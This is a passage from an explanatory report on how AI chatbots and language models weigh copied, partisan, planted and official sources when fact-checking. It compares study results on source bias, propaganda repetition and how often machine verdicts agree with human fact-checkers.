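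A single value of r also treats affirmations and denials alike, which is wrong for a source with an interest in the answer. The general rule is to multiply the odds by the probability of the source's statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Imagine a ministry that affirms 95% of true claims that flatter the government and 60% of false ones. Its affirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.6, but its denial divides them by 8. The same reasoning applies to Holtz-Eakin, the centre-right economist whose agreement helped to confirm a Democrat's claim about the cost of shutdowns. (A later section covers partisan sources.)

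### Copies in the news

Copying between news outlets is common enough to matter. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-identical copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles.

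They also labelled 150 of the matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 came from news agency stories, 40 from sharing between outlets with the same owner, 22 from other syndicated material, and eight from the same press release or statement. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether LLMs treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, using only reports from invented outlets as evidence. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted as true.

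| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

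The two smaller models, both from 2024, accepted far more claims after three copies than after one report, and the note made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 apparently responded to the number of outlet names, since it accepted nothing when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

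Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the note but overcorrected. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, so the note should have left the model's acceptance rate near 64%. Instead, the model accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. It also accepted claims more often when three reports were worded differently than when they were identical, although different wording does not prove that reporters worked independently.

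The best models of late 2026 can combine dependent reports correctly when they are given all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources. The prompt stated how reliable each report was, which ones shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.70, the correct value. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three verbatim copies as 2.9 independent reports.

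A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This reduced Haiku's errors when the reports were copies but increased them when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol also became less accurate on independent reports, because they followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence. A fact-checker rarely knows how closely its sources depend on each other, and the experiment does not show whether these models could work that out.

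Another option is to remove the copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, while Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points.

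Copied articles are hard to detect. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an LLM had reworded. A second test, which checks whether an article adds names or figures missing from the earlier one, caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles. But it caught only 17% of stories that journalists had adapted from a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures. Most such stories would therefore still count as independent confirmation.

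### Telling a model about the publisher

With the copies removed, a model still has to weigh sources of unequal quality. Ge and colleagues built a test called CONFACT to measure how well models do this and whether information about publishers helps. They took 3,180 claims with true or false verdicts from two existing collections and turned each into a yes-or-no question. In September 2024, they collected the top ten Google results for each question. GPT-4 labelled the pages as supporting or refuting the claim, and 611 claims had pages on both sides. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them, of which 51 were true and 236 false.

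Three small open models from 2024 answered the questions using the five most relevant paragraphs from the search results. Ge's team supplied information about publishers at three stages. One method removed pages from publishers with low credibility before ranking the paragraphs. Another added a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score, so that paragraphs from more credible publishers ranked higher. The third did not change the ranking but put a written description of the publisher next to each paragraph in the prompt. The table shows macro F1 on the 287 claims, using MBFC's information about publishers.

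| Method | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publisher information, direct answer | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| No publisher information, reasoning first | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote among paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pages from low-rated publishers removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Credibility score added to ranking | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Description in prompt, direct answer | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
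| Description in prompt, reasoning first | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Putting the description in the prompt helped most, especially when the model had to explain the conflict before answering. Adding credibility to the ranking made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues suggest this is because the most credible publisher may not have the most relevant page, and because a single score discards most of the information in the description. Removing pages made almost no difference.

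Majority voting had the highest accuracy of the methods in the table, 83%, but only because it answered "no" nearly every time.

Publisher descriptions helped only slightly, raising macro F1 by between almost nothing and 0.04 when the prompting style stayed the same. Ge and colleagues report a gain of ten percentage points for Llama-3.1 on the full set of 611 claims, but their results show a gain of about three at most when the prompting style is held constant. The smaller set has only 51 true claims, so a handful of different answers could produce gains of this size. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, although GPT-4o showed no clear advantage over them.

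Many publishers have no MBFC rating, so Ge's team also had an LLM write descriptions of publishers from headlines, Wikipedia and the results of 42 searches for each. These descriptions did not clearly improve on MBFC's information alone, and some were wrong. In one, the LLM described Tax Research UK, a critic of the Conservative government, as highly reliable. When asked whether Britain's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives, the model followed that source and gave the wrong answer.

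Ge and colleagues examined 50 of Llama-3.1's errors and found that the model often sided with three weak sources against one authoritative source, which they describe as a bias toward the majority. By the odds formula, however, siding with the majority is sometimes correct. Three independent sources with r = 0.7 should outweigh one with r = 0.9, as in the earlier example, but three with r = 0.6 should not, since the claim they support would have only a 27% probability of being true. Whether the model's choice was a bias therefore depends on how reliable the three sources were and whether they had copied each other.

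### What sways models without instructions

Chatbots often see only a publisher's name or web address. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that models at the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

More recent work shows that models do respond to the name of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. Each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Overall, the models ranked government first and newspapers second, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers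 with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models chose it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people who supported the claim.

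Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Real publishers' names also influence models' choices, sometimes more than the content does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by having them choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour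 any outlet did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

The form of a source's name also affected the results. When comparing sources by journalistic standards, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. In these tests, models selected articles or judged which source had higher standards, so the results do not directly show how a model would decide whether a claim is true.

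The pattern persists in newer models, at least outside news. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of results in which one met a requirement of the user's request that the other did not. When the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the models picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). When the websites were swapped, they picked the worse one only 2% of the time.

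The wording of a statement can affect its credibility as much as the status of the speaker. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared how people and LLMs rate vague, spiritual-sounding statements from a scientist and from a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible. The models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 comparisons, but rated him much lower when he made equally empty statements in the vocabulary of physics. Their ratings seemed to depend on whether the words suited the speaker.

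How credible a model says a source is does not reliably predict how it will use that source. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated ratings with their use of sources in 195 combinations of models and sources. In 38 of them, the model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when their facts conflicted.

Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap in problems from arithmetic, logic and science. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. If the same happens in fact-checking, a model could correctly identify a page as unreliable and still repeat its claim. The models also adopted wrong answers more readily when they already assigned them a high probability, so a source's influence depended on its claim as well as its identity.

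### When a publisher's rating helps

Critics of source ratings object that a publisher's record is weak evidence about a particular article. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they treated credibility as fixed, although it can vary with the topic and over time. A site might be right 95% of the time about football, 50% about medicine and 70% overall. Using the overall figure multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 2.33 whenever the site affirms it. The correct multiplier is 19 for claims about football and 1 for claims about medicine.

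Even a rating for a single topic may overstate how reliable a source is on the claims people check, which tend to be unusual. A newspaper that reports thousands of routine facts correctly may do much worse on the few that are in dispute. The publisher may also be the wrong thing to rate. When a local paper reprints a story from a news agency, the agency's record matters more than the paper's.

These are good reasons not to let a rating decide a verdict when better evidence is available. If an article on the cost of a shutdown links to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, a checker can read the estimate, and the article's publisher hardly matters. But when an article names no documents or witnesses, the publisher's record may be the only evidence a checker has. This is often true of new claims.

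Song and colleagues' results fit this view. Their models relied less on the website's name once the researchers filled in missing details about the items. A rating is therefore most useful as an initial estimate of r, which the checker should revise as it gets more information about the article.

If every available source has a low rating, a system can also decline to give a verdict, but it should not call the claim false for that reason alone. Support from a source with r = 0.5 does not change the odds that the claim is true, and support counts against a claim only if the source is wrong more often than it is right.

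## When sources are partisan, planted or officially wrong

A source's overall credibility rating can mislead when the source has a stake in a particular answer. Chatbots cite partisan outlets, which tend to err in favour of their own side; propaganda networks, which publish falsehoods for others to find; and governments, which report on their own conduct.

### Why chatbots cite left-leaning sites

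DeVerna and colleagues examined which sites GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited when they used search to check claims from PolitiFact. Apart from PolitiFact itself, the sites they cited most often included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

The team gave each site a reliability score from NewsGuard and a political leaning score from DomainDemo, a dataset that describes who shared links to a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. The leaning score runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared, to +1, for one that only Republicans shared. Most of the cited sites had high reliability scores and left-leaning audiences. The most common combination was a reliability score of 100 and a leaning score of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's own scores. The pattern remained when the team left out PolitiFact, and when it replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another list.

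DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations. The model or its search system may favour left-leaning sites. Alternatively, reliable sites may tend to have left-leaning audiences, in which case a system that chose sources purely for reliability would produce the same pattern.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. In the experiment by Khan's team, models changed their choice of article when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, so the text alone did not determine their choice. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from the first three leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. If the supply of reliable pages were the only cause, all four should have leaned the same way. But Forum AI judged the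 chatbots' answers, and bias can enter those after the search as well as during it.

Conservative critics make the same case with individual examples. Fox News reported on three chatbots' answers to a question about the latest developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate. The answers included little about a controversy that Fox had covered. Gemini listed four favourable developments, briefly mentioned scrutiny of Platner's past and cited a CNN video. One question about one candidate is weak evidence of a general bias, and Fox has an interest in how often chatbots cite it.

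The second explanation depends on the ratings being fair. If NewsGuard marked down conservative outlets for their politics, its scores would themselves create a link between reliability and left-leaning audiences. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* describes research that looked for this bias and found none. This finding makes the second explanation more plausible, but it does not show how the models choose among sites with equal ratings.

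To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record every page a search returned, then check whether the model chose left-leaning pages over right-leaning ones with the same rating. DeVerna's team had only the pages the models cited. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much of the lean each accounts for.

The leaning score also describes a site's audience, and an accurate news agency report does not become partisan because Democrats share it. Partisanship matters for a verdict when an outlet's errors favour one side. The outlet's reports then deserve more weight when they hurt that side than when they help it, as with the self-serving ministry in the previous section, and a single rating cannot capture this difference. Outlets with the same politics are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is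 weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent outlets.

### Campaign material posing as local news

Some partisan sites have no track record on which to rate their credibility. Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, a reporter asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th District cared about affordability. ChatGPT said at the top of its answer that the Democrat Sean McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and it cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that the site had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

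The Beacon was one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight linked them to a larger group of 37 sites, which mostly promoted Democrats. Huo could not establish who ran them. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one candidate said she did not know who was responsible. Conservative groups have used the same tactic for longer. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes sham local news as a practice more often associated with them, but one that had spread across the political spectrum.

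ChatGPT's statement about McCann may have been true, but ChatGPT compared the candidates using a page written to promote one of them. The Beacon's hidden source code labelled its articles as news, and its name resembled a local paper's. Models may treat sites with such names as more reliable, since two of the three models in Loru's study associated the words "local news" with reliability.

A checker could have noticed that every story on the site was about the same candidate. A simpler rule would be to set r near 0.5 for any publisher without a track record. Some systems already do better than ChatGPT did. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

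### Thirty questions about foreign falsehoods

Governments also plant stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and its fact-checks of them. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

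NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then judged whether each answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called an answer a debunk only if it did all three, muddled if it did some, and a complete failure if it did none.

The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time on average, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse but still debunked a majority overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's debunked fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The comparison is uneven because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than 15.

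NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search results. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient, since a page could pass with one good link that a user might never click. The chatbots still had a lower rate of complete failure than the search engines, while the AI summaries had a higher rate.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context. Some muddled answers did include a warning, but a reader could easily miss it. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. The answer did mention a lack of official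 confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

The test may overstate how well chatbots resist new propaganda, because NewsGuard had already investigated every story. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports. Claude's unsuccessful answers fit this pattern, citing state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The propaganda may have misled Claude, or the harder questions may have had fewer good sources to cite.

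NPR asked its questions only in English, but results can differ by language. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods and found that users were far more likely to encounter them in Mandarin than in English.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

In 2025, researchers argued about how often and why chatbots repeat stories planted by Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. An American nonprofit estimated that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), which concluded that the network's real targets were search engines and AI models.

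NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no clear answer in the rest. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten gave reasons, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

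Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 supported a falsehood. The table compares the two studies with NPR's later test.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
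| Date | Published March 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Types of question | Neutral, leading, malicious | Neutral | Neutral, leading |
| Result | 34% repeated the falsehood | 5% supported the falsehood | About 25% failed to debunk it |

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist trying to generate misinformation, and another third assumed that the falsehood was true. Alyukov's team asked neutral yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. NewsGuard defends its prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* because some users do have false assumptions or bad intentions. This is a fair reason to test such prompts, but writing propaganda on request is a different fault from misinforming a curious reader, and a combined rate doesn't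 show how often each occurs.

The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it included a caution, whereas Alyukov's team counted only responses that confirmed the claim.

Timing may explain some of the rest. NewsGuard says it tests falsehoods while they are spreading, and that later tests benefit from debunks published since. A researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. This fits NewsGuard's explanation, although the models had also changed by then.

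The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods so that AI systems will absorb them. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They found links to Pravda sites in 34 responses, all to narrow questions such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions on widely covered topics, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no such links. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links on every kind of topic.

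Problems that appear mainly on obscure topics are weak evidence against grooming through search results, because mass propaganda would have the most effect where it has little competition. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover well. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, writing for Lawfare, accepts both grooming and data voids as causes.

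Neither study shows that Pravda caused most of the errors. NewsGuard's rate means that 151 of 450 responses repeated a falsehood, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the falsehood. At least 95 of the 151 therefore cited no Pravda article, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources and could have used Pravda content without showing it. In Alyukov's study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a falsehood, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses with Pravda links but seldom supported the falsehoods. Gemini may have learned the falsehoods in training, found them on other sites or guessed.

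For someone building a fact-checker, the motive behind a false page matters less than whether a better page exists. Blocking known propaganda sites helps, but is only a partial solution. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes a filter that stopped a model from citing the Russian propaganda network, which by then had more than 200 sites. NewsGuard sells data for such filters, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. But the network keeps adding domains, and blocking them leaves the original Russian sources online.

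Planted stories can also reach sites that no filter would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found articles from the Pravda network among Wikipedia's references. A model that treats Wikipedia as reliable could pick up a claim from the network without using any of the network's own sites. To catch this, a checker has to trace a page's references back to the claim's origin.

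### When the official statement is wrong

Official sources pose a harder problem because a checker can't just exclude them. A government often holds the only direct evidence about its spending, laws or military operations, but it also has an interest in how that evidence looks. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited most included those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Senate. The Senate's domain carries both the official record of votes and senators' press releases, so a single rating for the domain would treat the two as equally reliable.

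The US military's first account of a drone strike in Kabul was wrong. On 29 August 2021, US Central Command said it had hit a vehicle and eliminated an imminent threat to the city's airport from the local branch of Islamic State. Three days later General Mark Milley, the country's highest-ranking officer, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September *The New York Times* reported, using security-camera footage and interviews, that the driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that the strike had been a mistake, that it had killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and that the vehicle probably had no connection to Islamic State.

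Central Command had the drone's footage, so it was the best-informed source on the strike, but it also had the strongest motive to call the strike a success. Milley's statement added little evidence because he was relying on the same military. A fact-checker that gave official statements an r of 0.95 would have put the odds at 19 to 1 that the strike had removed a threat. McKenzie's later statement deserved more weight than the original one because it went against his side's interest.

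A checker can handle such cases by separating what the source said from whether it was true. "Central Command said that the strike removed a threat" was true on 29 August, and the announcement proved it. "The strike removed a threat" needed evidence from outside the military, and until that appeared the right verdict was "not enough evidence". Each verdict also needs a date, and the checker should search again for corrections, because an old announcement can stay online without a link to its retraction.

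ChatGPT drew this distinction in one of NPR's examples. Asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts and had not been audited. A reader could see both what the sources reported and why the number was doubtful.

Attributions also need checking. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France attributed to *Le Point* a statement the magazine had never made. A checker should look for the statement on the website of the magazine or ministry that supposedly made it.

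Attribution can also be a way to avoid a verdict. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports" in about a third of the responses that cited the sites without endorsing their claims. Saying that Russia and Ukraine blame each other for shelling the monastery is accurate, but it does not tell the reader who did it.

An interested party can also be right when reputable outlets are wrong. In 2025, social media users claimed that planes from Cargolux, a Luxembourg cargo airline, had flown to Iran. Cargolux denied it. The British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rates 75 out of 100, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it rates 100, both spread the claim. A fact-checker relying on ratings alone would have favoured the outlets over the airline. NewsGuard looked up the flights on Flightradar24, an independent tracking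 service, and found that none had entered Iranian airspace.

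## How closely machine verdicts match those of human fact-checkers

Researchers usually test an automated system's verdicts by comparing them with a human fact-checker's, but fact-checkers don't always agree with one another, which limits what the comparison can show. In tests on posts from 2025, chatbots matched fact-checkers somewhat less often than fact-checkers matched each other. Much of the disagreement, among both people and machines, was over claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false.

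### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim compared 1,503 fact-checks that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker published between 2013 and 2016, according to *FACTors* (2025), a paper on a dataset of published fact-checks. Both organisations had checked 77 of the same claims, and they agreed on 49 of them, or 64%.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found much closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. A program identified 749 claims that both had checked, and their ratings conflicted on 228 of them, according to an appendix. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, the researchers counted only one real conflict. The two organisations therefore agreed on about 70% of their shared claims, or nearly all of them if small differences in rating don't count as disagreement.

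Raw percentages like these can be flattering. Two people who each labelled 90% of claims false at random would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people who sorted Grok's replies for Wack and Warren agreed 84% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement, so their kappa was 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more than two raters and can count a large disagreement on a graded scale as worse than a small one.

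Fact-checking organisations choose what they check, so the claims that more than one of them checks may be clearer than average. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts verified claims they had not chosen, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.39. Senior experts then settled the reference verdicts, and an AI judge scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against these.

Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 cases in which the AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An apparent AI error can therefore be a mistake in the experts' verdict, but the review did not cover claims that the AI wrongly accepted.

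### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of fact-checking by chatbots in everyday use. It covers English-language requests that X users sent to two bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren report that the latest version, from September 2026, includes 1,555,275 requests.

In the version from February 2026, the researchers compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a significantly higher rate than either bot's.

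It is tempting to treat 64.0% as the highest score a system could reach, but a perfect system would do better. Suppose that there are three labels, that each fact-checker is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both make the same mistake:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / 2

For agreement of 64%, p is 0.79, so a system that was always right would match a fact-checker 79% of the time. Grok, with 54.5% agreement, would have been right about 65% of the time, and Perplexity, with 57.7%, about 69%. On these assumptions, the bots were 9 to 14 percentage points less accurate than the fact-checkers, a larger gap than the difference in agreement suggests. Fact-checkers often read the same sources and share some errors, in which case they are less accurate than their agreement implies.

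Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. These versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did. Their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the rate among fact-checkers, though a sample of 100 posts is small enough to hide a moderate difference. The bot's lower rate suggests that the way X had set it up reduced its agreement with fact-checkers, but the API versions may also have been newer, or may have answered later, when more evidence was online.

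The September version of the paper has a larger sample and a smaller gap. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Wack and Warren, who report these figures, do not say whether the verdicts came from the bot or the API. If they came from the bot, its earlier shortfall may have been largely due to the small sample.

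The two bots often disagreed. Of the posts that both had rated, they agreed on 52.6%, while on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. They differed less on the remaining third. When one said true and the other false, at least one was badly wrong, whatever the fact-checkers would have said.

Users of the two bots also differ politically. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of the two parties therefore tend to consult bots that frequently give different answers. (A later section covers the same team's experiment on how these verdicts affect beliefs.)

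### Five models on 997 claims

Newer models with web search still disagree. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) gave five models the same 1,000 claims, which users had submitted to the fact-checking platform Lenz since May 2026. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Each could search the web and had to choose one of five grades, from True to False, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. All five gave a usable verdict on 997 claims.

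Kosta Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, and his two co-authors have Lenz email addresses. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. The study has no reference verdicts, so it measures disagreement, not error. The table shows the gap between the two most distant verdicts on each claim.

| Largest gap between two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
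| None (all five agreed) | 365 | 37% |
| One grade, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two grades, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three grades, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| Four grades (True and False) | 34 | 3% |

The models did not all agree on 63% of claims, but they usually differed by only one grade. Ordinal alpha, a measure of agreement that treats small gaps as less serious, was 0.77, below the 0.80 commonly required for labels to be considered reliable.

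These results do set a minimum number of errors. If each claim has one correct grade and the most popular verdict was always right, one model was wrong on 246 claims, two on 274, and at least three on the 112 claims where no grade had a majority. This adds up to at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, so the models' average accuracy on this scale was at most 77%. It could have been much lower, because all five models search the same web and may well make the same mistakes.

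The models disagreed partly because they used the scale differently. Gemini rated 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Sonar rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. These two agreed on only 49% of claims, the lowest rate for any pair. Gemini and Grok agreed most often, on 76%.

Agreement also varied by subject, with verdicts at least two grades apart on 30% of health claims, compared with 13% of history claims. Health questions often depend on studies that conflict or apply only to certain patients, whereas the facts of a historical event may have been settled long ago.

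The study's design probably raised disagreement in some ways and lowered it in others. Lenz had reworded the claims to remove ambiguous and emotional language, so disagreement about users' original wording could be greater. But the models had to give a verdict on every claim, which may have created disagreement that an "unverifiable" option would have avoided. Each model judged each claim only once, though the same model can give different answers to the same question. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid output for 145 claims, and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, supplied nearly all of the missing verdicts.

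The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers. Jordanov and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of whether the models will agree, but in their data the lowest of the five models' ratings was a useful warning of disagreement. Verdicts were two or more grades apart on only 3% of the 451 claims where all five models gave a rating of 9 or 10, compared with 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave 6 or less. Someone who asks only one chatbot does not have this warning, because they see only one rating.

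A single model's confidence rating is harder to interpret because the models use the scale differently, and alpha for these ratings was only 0.44. Gemini gave 96% of its answers a 9 or 10, while Claude did so for about half, so an 8 from Gemini may indicate more doubt than an 8 from Claude. The study also had no reference verdicts, so it cannot show whether confident answers were more often correct.

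### Why mixed verdicts are hardest

The models in the Lenz study agreed far more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The table groups the 885 claims that at least three models graded the same and shows how often models gave each grade with high confidence.

| Grade | Claims with this majority verdict | All five models agreed | Answers with this grade rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
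| True | 502 | 54% | 92% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% | 49% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% | 46% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% | 55% |
| False | 148 | 51% | 84% |

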